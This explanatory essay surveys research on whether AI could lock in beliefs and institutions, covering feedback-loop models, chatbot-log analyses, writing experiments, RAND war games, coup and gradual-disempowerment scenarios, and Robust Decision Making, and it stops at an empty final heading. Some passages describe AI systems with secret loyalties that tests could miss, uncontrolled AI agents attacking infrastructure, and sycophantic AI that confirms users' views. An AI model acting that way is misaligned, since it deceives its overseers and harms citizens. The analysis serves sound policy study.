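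Whether real chatbots are above the threshold depends on how their confidence grows with the number of users. If an AI treats a million users as separate sources, and users give it a trust weight of 0.1, it reaches the threshold by giving each user a weight of only 0.00001. But if the weights it gives all users add up to 1, as when it averages their views, the multiplier equals λ₂, the weight users give the AI. Lock-in would then require people to count the AI's evidence at more than face value. The paper argues that people do trust AI too much, but does not estimate either weight for a real chatbot.

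Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some laboratory evidence about users' trust. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. People may be less willing to change their political views than their judgements of faces they have just seen for the first time.

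Double counting may also be fixable. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to train language models to distinguish new evidence from repeated evidence. The training reduced amplification in a simulated loop, but human users would still have to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

### Simulated conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 language-model agents discussing four topics from Reddit's "Change My View" forum over 200 rounds. One topic was whether history would judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure by her own ideals because she did not retire from the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the agents consulted an AI authority that had access to the group's beliefs, and then restated their own. Diversity of belief fell on all four topics, and the groups ended up near an extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9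 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened across eight runs with different starting beliefs.

The instructions made this outcome more likely by telling the agents that the authority was an expert, and that they must take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. The agents also received no evidence from outside the conversation, whereas in the mathematical model private observations pull people towards the truth. The simulation therefore shows that repeated consultation can reduce diversity among such agents, but it does not test the threshold. It also can't show that the agents converged on a false belief, because there is no agreed right answer about Ginsburg's legacy.

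*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), a more recent simulation, comes closer to testing whether a belief is hard to reverse. It compares how hard it is to establish a belief in a population of agents with how hard it is to remove it afterwards. For agents that used a Mistral model, the gap between the two was zero for a plausible claim, 0.159 for a borderline one and 0.248 for an implausible one. Implausible claims were harder to establish, but once all the agents agreed on them, they held them as firmly as more plausible ones.

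Simulations without people may overstate how far a real population would converge. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while networks that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in networks of people and AI systems.

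### What people typed into ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real life by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", and arranged them in a tree with general concepts at the top and specific ones at the bottom. Their main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

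Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how closely related two randomly chosen concepts are. If the tree contains *T* concepts, and the smallest branch that includes both of the chosen ones contains *B*, then

*D* = 1 − log(average of *T* / *B*) / log *T*

Diversity is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts where every pair shared a branch of 1,000, it would be 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

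Over the year, the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Both changes were statistically significant. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. People may have used the two models for different tasks, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference on moral and political subjects.

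They also tested what happened when the website switched to a new version of a model. Their method, a regression kink design, fits one trend before the switch and another after it, and looks for a sudden change of slope. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden change on that date would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three switches for which they had data:

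- The results for GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 were broadly similar on other measures of diversity.
- For GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, only two of six measures showed a significant downturn, and one pointed upwards.

A further test covered the most active 1% of users and controlled for their identity, their language, the date and other factors. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after version changes, but only two results were significant, both from secondary measures that don't account for how closely concepts are related. The main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). The researchers describe their evidence as early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

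Even a clear drop would not establish that the loop caused it, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human writing. If it gave shorter answers, people would ask different follow-up questions, and the concepts in their messages would change even if their opinions did not. The measure also reflects the subjects people mention more than the positions they take. A thousand people asking about abortion could get much the same score whether they all agreed or were evenly split.

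*Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* found that styles converged as people remixed each other's AI-generated pictures, but could not separate the effect of people's choices from that of the image models.

### Experiments on opinions

Experiments identify causes better because researchers randomly assign who gets the AI. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. Some had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, these participants' views moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those of people who accepted none of its suggestions. Warning participants about the bias, before or after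 they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

A shift like this could decide a close referendum, but it would not necessarily make opinions less diverse. If everyone moves half a point in the same direction, they disagree as much as before. Opinions become more alike only if people who start further from the AI's position move more than those who already share it.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an AI model that was not deliberately biased. One hundred people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use the model however they liked. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. But the 27 heavy users had chosen to rely on the AI, and people without a firm opinion may be more inclined to let it write for them.

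The same researchers avoided this problem by having models from three companies edit 86 essays that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The edits pushed the essays in a common direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. The students' own revisions had been smaller and more varied. This is good evidence that AI makes texts more alike, although people can reject such edits, and those who accept them may still keep their opinions.

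Other experiments show that the effect depends on the chatbot's design. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that argued against people's views changed their opinions more than the other two kinds tested. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and *Just the Facts* (2026) investigates why in experiments with 1,290 and 903 participants. When people give up a conspiracy theory, opinion becomes less diverse, but the population also becomes less confident in a false belief.

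*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models people who reason perfectly but consult an AI that gives them only examples consistent with what they already think. In the model, the share of people who hold each view stays the same on average, but individuals become more certain that they are right. Society could thus lock in many false beliefs at once without any loss of diversity, and a researcher who tracked only diversity would miss it.

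### Experiments on writing and ideas

More experiments have measured diversity in stories and ideas than in opinions. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from an AI. Readers considered these writers' stories more creative and better written, but the stories were also more alike. Similarity rose only slightly, by less than one point on a score that averaged about 90 without AI.

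*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated this experiment with ideas from AI models playing various characters, and found no significant change in how similar the stories were. It compared only 97 participants' stories, a third as many as the original, but its estimates suggested slightly more diversity and were precise enough to make an effect as large as the original one unlikely. The original loss of diversity may therefore have happened because everyone drew on the same narrow source.

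Overall, the evidence still leans towards a loss of diversity. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which combines earlier studies, found that people who used AI produced less diverse ideas, by 0.86 standard deviations. That is usually considered a large effect, but it rests on only six results, and the confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas written entirely by AI were less diverse than people's in all five datasets it examined. Those AI ideas came from older models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. According to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), it is unclear whether this sameness will persist as models improve.

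*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) reports a large experiment in which people suggested new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples, some of which came from AI. The AI examples made people's ideas more diverse but did not change their average creativity. Participants saw AI ideas mixed with human ones and could not ask the AI for help, so the experiment resembles reading a website that contains some AI text more than writing with a chatbot. AI may increase the variety of ideas when it adds to the sources people already have and reduce variety when it replaces those sources.

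### Whether the effects outlast the exposure

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's ideas become varied again as soon as they stop using AI. If so, a society could undo the loss of variety simply by changing its tools. About half of the 61 students in the study used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days, while the others worked alone. On day 30, when nobody had help, the former ChatGPT users were no more creative than the others, but their ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33. Before the experiment, the two groups had been nearly the same, at 0.35 and 0.36.

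This is direct evidence of persistence, but the last measurement used only one task, thinking of uses for a sponge. People also have little reason to defend such ideas or act on them later. A month is short compared with the decades over which a person forms political opinions.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment that followed people for two months after an AI tried to correct their misconceptions. Over that time, their advantage over people who had talked to the AI about a neutral topic shrank by 15.8 points. About 62% of this change occurred because the neutral group's beliefs improved, so most of it was not due to the correction wearing off. The AI group's position relative to people who had read a textbook refutation did not detectably change.

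The reanalysis also shows that reporting that an effect persisted is incomplete unless researchers specify how long it lasted and compared with whom. The same applies to lock-in, because people who never used AI may also converge over the years through schools, television or social media.

These experiments remove the AI, but in real life people may keep using it, so an effect that faded within a week in an experiment could last as long as the chatbots did. This would be lock-in of the technology, which would end if people switched to other sources. The model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* predicts a stronger lock-in, in which citizens remain confident because they have counted the same evidence many times. Records of that evidence could survive in books, laws and training data after the original adviser has gone.

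### From lost diversity to lasting institutions

Qiu and colleagues treat lost diversity as an early sign of lock-in, but acknowledge that it is a weaker condition than lock-in itself. Lost diversity would make an institution last only if people agreed on more than the words they use, and if that agreement affected how they vote, hire or judge. The institution would then have to adopt rules or habits that survive when opinion changes again. Most of the evidence concerns only the texts people produce. *The convergence paradox* cautions that such statistics describe collections of texts and reveal little about any individual mind.

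The best evidence from inside an institution concerns scientific peer review. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-written reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, where AI had written or heavily edited 21% of the reviews. The AI reviews gave less weight to clarity and significance and more to reproducibility and scalability, and their scores were one point higher on average. Researchers who want their papers accepted might start writing for these criteria, and future models would then learn from those papers. Qiu and colleagues mention this loop as a place to look for lock-in. But the comparison covers only one year, reviewers who rely on AI may have differed from the rest anyway, and the conference can change its rules before the next round.

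Institutions can also become more alike without anyone's opinion changing. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. If every pension office used the same model to assess claims, a person wrongly refused by one office would probably be refused by the others too. The harm would be permanent only if the offices could not replace the model.

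Agreement protects an institution only if people agree on keeping it. When most people want to replace it, disagreement about the alternative can keep it in place. Suppose the pension charter could be amended by a two-thirds vote. If 90% of citizens disliked it but split evenly among three alternatives, each alternative would have only 30% support, and the charter would survive. If AI persuaded them all to prefer the same alternative, they would have enough votes to replace it.

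A stronger test would study an institution over time and then remove the AI. For example, a conference could randomly assign some subject areas to use AI reviewers for several years and others to use only people, and then ban AI reviews everywhere. If the first group's criteria stayed different after new human reviewers had replaced the old ones, that would be evidence that AI had changed the institution and not just the texts it produced.

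## Scenario exercises and expert forecasts

A government that has to decide on its pension charter this year cannot wait for an experiment that takes several. Planners in this position often use scenario planning, in which they describe a few contrasting futures and check how each plan would do in them. They begin with the driving forces, meaning developments that matter a great deal to the decision and that nobody can predict. For the pension fund, one such force might be who controls the most capable AI systems. Another might be whether the state keeps enough trained staff to run the fund without AI. If each force can go two ways, there are four futures:

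| Future | Permanent charter | Ordinary law |
|---|---|---|
| Many organisations control AI, and trained staff stay | Pays reliably, but nobody can correct the drafters' mistakes | Parliament can correct mistakes, and can also raid the reserves |
| Many organisations control AI, and trained staff leave | Few people even notice the mistakes | Parliament can change the rules, but needs AI to tell it what the changes would do |
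| A few people control AI, and trained staff stay | Holds only if those few cannot reach the systems that enforce it | Officials can refuse to carry out an unlawful change |
| A few people control AI, and trained staff leave | Whoever controls the AI controls the fund | Whoever controls the AI controls the fund |

Both plans fail in the last future, so keeping trained staff may matter more than the choice between a charter and a law. Finally, the planners name signs that would show which future is approaching, such as the number of officials who can still calculate a pension by hand. These signs help only while somebody can act on them, so the government has to look for them before it adopts an unamendable charter.

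A forecast gives the probability of an event that people can later check, while a scenario describes one way in which events could fit together, often with no probability attached. The more detail a scenario contains, the less likely it is to come true. A story with six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a 26% chance of happening as written. An unlikely scenario can still be useful if it reveals a weakness that would also matter in many other futures.

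### Using forecasts to build scenarios

RAND, an American policy research non-profit, has reviewed the forecasts of when AGI will arrive (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the human authors checked and revised.

Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2020. The median date on Metaculus moved from about 2070 that year to about 2033 in early 2026. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, it was 2116. None of the forecast dates had arrived when Sarma and colleagues wrote, so nobody had a track record on the question. They also cite an analysis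 of 95 earlier predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

They therefore advise planners to build scenarios from the forecasts rather than plan around a single date. Some experts expect today's methods to produce AGI by the early 2030s, while others think it needs new ideas and could take until the 2050s. The pension planners could treat each view as a scenario. If AGI comes by 2030, the fund may have AI that can run it before parliament has auditors who can check it. If AGI takes until 2050, a charter signed now could commit the fund for decades to systems that need constant human correction.

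Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional forecasts. Officials who know that something has a 20% chance of happening still don't know whether they can change it. The government would learn more from two forecasts of how likely the pension rules are to be the same in 2060, one with the charter and one without it, because the difference between them estimates the charter's effect.

Planners should also decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI systems doing more than half of all AI research. But the review advises against trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to challenge it for years, and policy did not change dramatically in response to any one of these. This is weak evidence against trip wires, because governments had not promised to respond. Leaving the response to judgment is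 also risky, because officials can decide each year that the signs are not yet clear enough.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore observed that chips improved at a steady pace, the industry adopted that pace as a target, and Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Similarly, a government that expects the first country with AGI to dominate permanently has a strong reason to race to build it first.

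### RAND's games and longer scenarios

In RAND's "Day After AGI" games, people respond to a single scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to sixteen participants spend two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers, without any preparation. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. In a second briefing, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected turn. Note-takers record which judgments the advice depended on and what the players wished they had prepared.

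RAND ran the game Robot Insurgency four times in 2025. In it, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players do not know who is responsible until the second briefing, set a week later, when they are told it was AI agents that nobody controls. In all four games, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. They wanted military measures to forestall a move against Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted to work with China to lock down networks if a runaway AI was responsible, and a government could hardly do both.

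Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. The players also asked for better ways to identify an attacker, but a scenario that hides the attacker's identity is almost bound to produce that request. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and one of the four groups had only one current or former official.

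*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another game. In it, China begins a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company says that it already has AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought that the first country with AGI would gain an advantage wanted the government to act so fast that it would have to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Better intelligence about the Chinese programme would have settled only part of this disagreement, because the players also differed over which outcome was worse.

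*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The players gave the highest priority to early warning of new diseases. Rich Girven of RAND says the purpose of the series is preparedness, not prediction.

The games are good for identifying the judgments that advice depends on, but they can show little about lock-in. The Robot Insurgency game covers about a week, and its designers tell players to assume the world is otherwise much as it is today. An emergency measure that players recommend might stay in force for decades, but no game runs long enough to show whether it would.

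*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by RAND's Pavel, Ke and colleagues, looks further ahead with eight written scenarios. A RAND newsletter describes three. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI, which strengthens US rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development puts the United States well ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI. The names are not neutral, since "The New '90s" recalls the decade after the Soviet collapse, which many Americans remember fondly but many Russians do not.

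Any of these situations might be temporary. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes two views of an early lead in AGI: that rivals will invest and imitate until the lead is gone, as they did with earlier technologies, or that AGI could let the leader entrench its position permanently.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The aim is to keep as many long-term options as possible whatever happens. They draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The strategy looks attractive if early leads erode, but if those leads last, a country in second place may lose its options anyway. Because the plan is meant to preserve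 American options, it could also leave other countries with fewer.

### Sudden coups and gradual loss of influence

Scenario authors describe two very different ways most people could permanently lose their say over institutions. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The report describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that many institutions later adopt. A few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

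*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. In this scenario, companies use AI because it is cheaper than workers, governments use it because it is faster than officials, and AI produces more and more of what people read and watch. Each decision can be sensible for whoever makes it, but together they remove the reasons institutions have had to serve people. This could happen without any single great advance in AI.

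A coup becomes hard to reverse once the group behind it no longer needs anyone who might refuse. If a president openly replaces the army with AI systems, citizens can see it coming and may be able to stop it. They have much less chance if the systems are secretly loyal to the group, because tests of behaviour could miss the loyalty. The decisive moment could then be the day the state installs the systems, years before anything visible happens.

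A gradual loss is almost entirely visible, but no single step looks decisive. Suppose 10% of the pension fund's trained staff leave each year and the fund replaces none of them. Half are gone within seven years and 88% within twenty. Parliament can vote to rebuild the staff at any time, but rebuilding gets harder each year because fewer people remain to train recruits. A gradual loss can also make a plot easier, because officials who have already left cannot refuse a plotter's orders.

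Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to put a date on the point of no return. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention draw governments towards visible crises and away from prevention. Experts in prevention leave, officials hand more decisions to AI, and eventually nobody can correct the values built into it. If *C* is the human capacity to question and change what AI recommends, *D* is the share of decisions left to AI, and *U* is 1 in years when people do not use their capacity and 0 otherwise, then

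*C*(*t* + 1) = *C*(*t*) × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*)

In Sahoo's model, officials who leave every decision to AI and never use their own judgment lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year and have about 6% left after fifteen years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15–20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 years with other rates of decline, and argues that the result is robust because that point always arrives. But nothing in the equation can make capacity rise, so varying the rates changes only how fast it falls. If the institution also rebuilt 8.5% of its original capacity each year, capacity would level off at half its original level instead of falling toward zero. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether governments would pay for that rebuilding, and the equation assumes they would not.

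The supporting data are weak too. One of the sources for how fast unused skills fade is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a psychology paper that covers short-term memory rather than skills and argues against decay over time. Sahoo also reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages cannot be shares of all federal spending, which is trillions of dollars a year. AGI also cannot explain a decline that began in 2007.

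Sahoo's proposed warning signs are more useful. They include how long experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention, how much slower officials are than the AI that advises them, and how often anyone challenges the AI's recommendations. Challenges could become rarer because staff check less carefully or because the recommendations improve. The pension fund could distinguish between the two by inserting known errors into the recommendations and counting how many the staff catch.

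One proposed remedy is a constitutionally protected prevention budget that only a supermajority could change. This would use a small lock-in to prevent a larger one, but like the pension charter, it would risk entrenching a mistake.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that scenarios of gradual loss contain only feedback that makes things worse. The societies in them slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise, vote and resist new technologies. The expectation of AGI could cause upheaval before AGI exists, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about a late stage, because a strike has little force once employers no longer need the strikers. Whether opposition prevents lock-in may therefore depend on whether it comes while people can still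 withhold something others need, such as their labour.

### Preparations that help in many scenarios

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) considers what a government would have to be able to do in each crisis rather than which crisis is most likely. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

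They consider four kinds of crisis: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. For each kind, they define three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. This makes it harder for planners to fill the list with whatever they happen to fear, as happened when the US government based its planning on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

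A capability is an action on a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each scenario, raters answer three questions:

- Does the capability apply?
- Could the government use it in time?
- Is it necessary, in that nothing else could do the job?

They then score the capability's effectiveness and its harm to others from 1 to 3. Finally, the government chooses a rule for ranking capabilities. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for harm.

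In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the five rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds, a government could start preparing before it agrees on a strategy. They treat the ranking as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The rankings are also similar partly because four of the five rules require the same minimum score for effectiveness. The remaining rule counts only capabilities that would stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use ranked first with 32%.

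The no-regret rule has a more serious flaw when applied to lock-in. An emergency power to shut down any data centre might help in 24 of 32 scenarios, but in the other eight a small group might use it to disable its opponents' AI. The power would score 75%, the same as a capability that helps in those 24 scenarios and does nothing in the rest. The rule is supposed to favour capabilities that never backfire, but it subtracts nothing when one does, and a single backfire could be permanent. A government could fix this by rejecting any capability that would make a lasting seizure of power easier in even one scenario. Training staff to pay pensions without AI would probably pass that test, and it would help after a cyberattack as well as during a coup.

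The method also favours scenarios with a clear trigger, because they show when a response must begin. A gradual loss of influence has no clear trigger, so the method is likely to miss it.

### Vivid stories and untested exercises

Eight scenarios cover very few of the possible futures. Three yes-or-no forces produce eight futures, but ten produce 1,024, and a plan that does well in a few of them may fail in the rest. Robust Decision Making therefore uses computers to test plans in thousands of futures.

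People also tend to believe a good story more than they should. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave a higher probability, although the two events together cannot be more likely than a break in relations alone. A coup makes a better story than the slow departure of pension staff, so officials who read about both may prepare too much for the coup.

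Hardly anyone has tested whether scenario exercises lead to better decisions. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with the Canadian government in 2025. Based on that exercise, its report *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary. RAND's reports on its games likewise record what participants said, but don't compare participants with people who had not played.

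A trial would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign officials to play a two-hour game or to spend two hours reading a briefing on the same crisis. Some months later, both groups would face a different crisis, and judges who did not know who had played would assess their decisions. The judges would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a good decision, which would be easier for a pandemic than for a choice between American leadership and an understanding with China. According to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND has already run hundreds of these games, so it should easily find enough players.

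## Robust Decision Making: testing options against many futures

Planners who use Robust Decision Making (RDM) test their options against hundreds or thousands of futures instead of four or eight. Each future is one complete set of assumptions, such as how fast the population ages, how often the AI makes mistakes, and whether a later government tries to seize the reserves. A computer works out how each option does in each future. The planners then look for a robust option, which does acceptably well in a wide range of futures even if it is best in none of them.

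RAND developed RDM around the turn of the millennium, after a long argument about what computer models are good for. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British fleet needed about two months to get there. Sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who built combat simulations to use that time to predict the war. The colleagues declined, saying their models gave insight, not predictions. RDM's developers later argued that the sceptics had asked for the wrong thing. They said a model that predicts badly could still have helped the British decide which forces to bring, by showing which choices would turn out badly under which assumptions. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) still argues against relying on predictions, which he says can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when both experts and officials are sure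 to be surprised.

### From framing to redesign

An RDM study starts with framing, in which the parties list their goals, their options and what they are unsure of. Analysts build a computer model that connects the three, then run it for each option under many combinations of assumptions. No single run is a forecast, and the parties need not agree on which combination is most likely.

Next, the analysts look for the conditions under which an option fails. Ten thousand runs are too many to check by eye, so they use algorithms to find short descriptions that cover most of the failures and few of the successes. They might find that the pension charter fails mainly when lifespans rise by more than fifteen years and the fund has fewer than 200 trained staff. The analysts thus learn from the results which forces matter, whereas a team writing narrative scenarios has to guess beforehand. The parties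 then change the option, or invent a new one, to cope with those failure conditions. They run the model again and search for futures in which the new version fails.

Robust Decision Making uses probabilities late in the analysis, if at all. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, studied whether the Port of Los Angeles should protect its terminals against extreme floods at the next upgrade. The terminals' edges are about 3.7 metres above mean sea level, but high-voltage cables run beneath the floor at 2.8 metres. The researchers first worked out the conditions under which protection would be worth its cost, and how likely those conditions would have to be to justify the investment. They then used climate science to judge whether the conditions were that likely. Scientists who disagree about the exact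 probability may still agree on whether it exceeds the threshold.

Sriver and colleagues assigned ordinary probabilities to the uncertainties they considered well understood and treated the others as deep. They point out that treating a deep uncertainty as well understood can produce a plan that fails when the estimate turns out to be wrong, while the opposite mistake only wastes computing time.

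### Carbon taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures

*Carrots and Sticks for New Technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), one of the earliest RDM studies, examines whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise cleaner technologies. In standard economic theory, a tax is enough. But a subsidy may help if a technology becomes cheaper as more people use it and nobody wants to go first, the same conditions that can let a worse technology win in Arthur's model.

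Their model contained many producers, each choosing between energy sources with high, medium and low emissions. The producers had imperfect information, and learned about a technology by using it or by asking others who had used it. Thirty numbers in the model were uncertain, including how fast costs would fall, how cautious producers were, and how much damage climate change would do. Robalino and Lempert required every combination of these numbers to reproduce the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. Emissions in the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten among the combinations that passed. A search algorithm then picked 1,611 futures from these combinations, making them as different from each other as possible.

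The researchers compared four policies: no action, a tax, a subsidy, and both together. They measured each policy's regret, which is how far world economic output under that policy fell short of output under the best of the four in a given future. No action and the subsidy alone did consistently worse than the others. The tax alone did best in futures where climate damage was slight and producers took up new technologies readily. The combination did best in most other futures, and its regret was relatively low where it was not the best. The tax alone had relatively higher regret in the futures where it was not the best.

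Robalino and Lempert based this comparison on the few uncertainties that mattered most. They then had an algorithm search the remaining uncertainties for a future that would overturn the result. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is a stricter test than most policy studies undergo, but all the futures share one set of equations, so the search could not find a failure that the model has no way to represent.

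The study assumed that later governments would keep to both policies' rules for changing course. This is one such failure, and it matters a great deal for lock-in. The tax would rise each year, but the government would return it to its original level in a recession. The subsidy would end for good once the technology had won a certain share of the market, or had failed to reach a minimum share after a set number of years. Drafters make a pension charter permanent because they do not trust later governments to keep to its rules, so a model for comparing charters would have to include governments that break them.

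### Plans that switch at warning signs

*Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) describes dynamic adaptive planning, a method centred on such rules. Planners adopt a basic plan, list the ways it could go wrong, and agree in advance on warning signs and on what to do when one appears. A related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, adds a map of possible sequences of actions. Every action on the map has a tipping point, the conditions beyond which it no longer meets its goal, and the map shows which other actions are still available there. Planners who use these maps call a pathway a lock-in if no options remain once it reaches its tipping point. The unamendable charter fits this definition as well as the broader one, a fall in the number of likely long-run outcomes. The planners' definition is narrower because it concerns only what they themselves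 can still do.

A pathway for the pension fund might begin with an ordinary law under which AI calculates the pensions and trained staff check them. If the staff miss too many planted errors, the government would return the calculations to people. It can do this only while enough people know how to do the work. Suppose that running the fund by hand takes 60% of today's staff, that 10% of the remaining staff leave each year, and that new recruits need three years of training. A warning sign set at 60% would come three years too late. The government would have to start recruiting when 82% of the staff remained, because three years of departures would reduce that to about 60%.

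Drescher (2026) notes in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* that when everyone has a reason to keep information secret for as long as possible, a warning sign may appear only when it is already time to act. Planners must then prepare for many events that will never happen, which is expensive. The same problem seems likely with AI systems that have secret loyalties, which might give no sign at all before a coup.

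The AI's authority could also vary with the evidence. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates an organisation that lets an AI system decide more when its advice proves reliable and less when its advice gets worse. In tests on artificial data, the organisation intervened more often when the AI got worse, and could restore the AI's authority when it improved. A real pension fund could reduce its AI's authority only if it still had people to take over the decisions.

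Info-gap analysis measures robustness differently, as how wrong a best estimate could be before an option stops meeting a minimum requirement. Suppose the drafters expect 2.5 workers per pensioner in 2060. If the permanent charter can pay the promised pension with as few as 2.1, its robustness is 0.4. If the ordinary law, which lets parliament adjust contributions, could do so with 1.6, its robustness is 0.9. Analysts also calculate opportuneness, the smallest favourable surprise that would be enough for an unexpectedly good result.

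The method's weakness is that it relies on its starting estimate. The ordinary law's larger margin is reassuring if the true figure is near 2.5 workers per pensioner. But if AI and medicine change working lives so much that there is one worker for every two pensioners, both options fail, and comparing their margins helps little. RDM analysts avoid this by testing options against futures from across the whole plausible range, although they still have to decide what is plausible.

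### The pension charter in three futures

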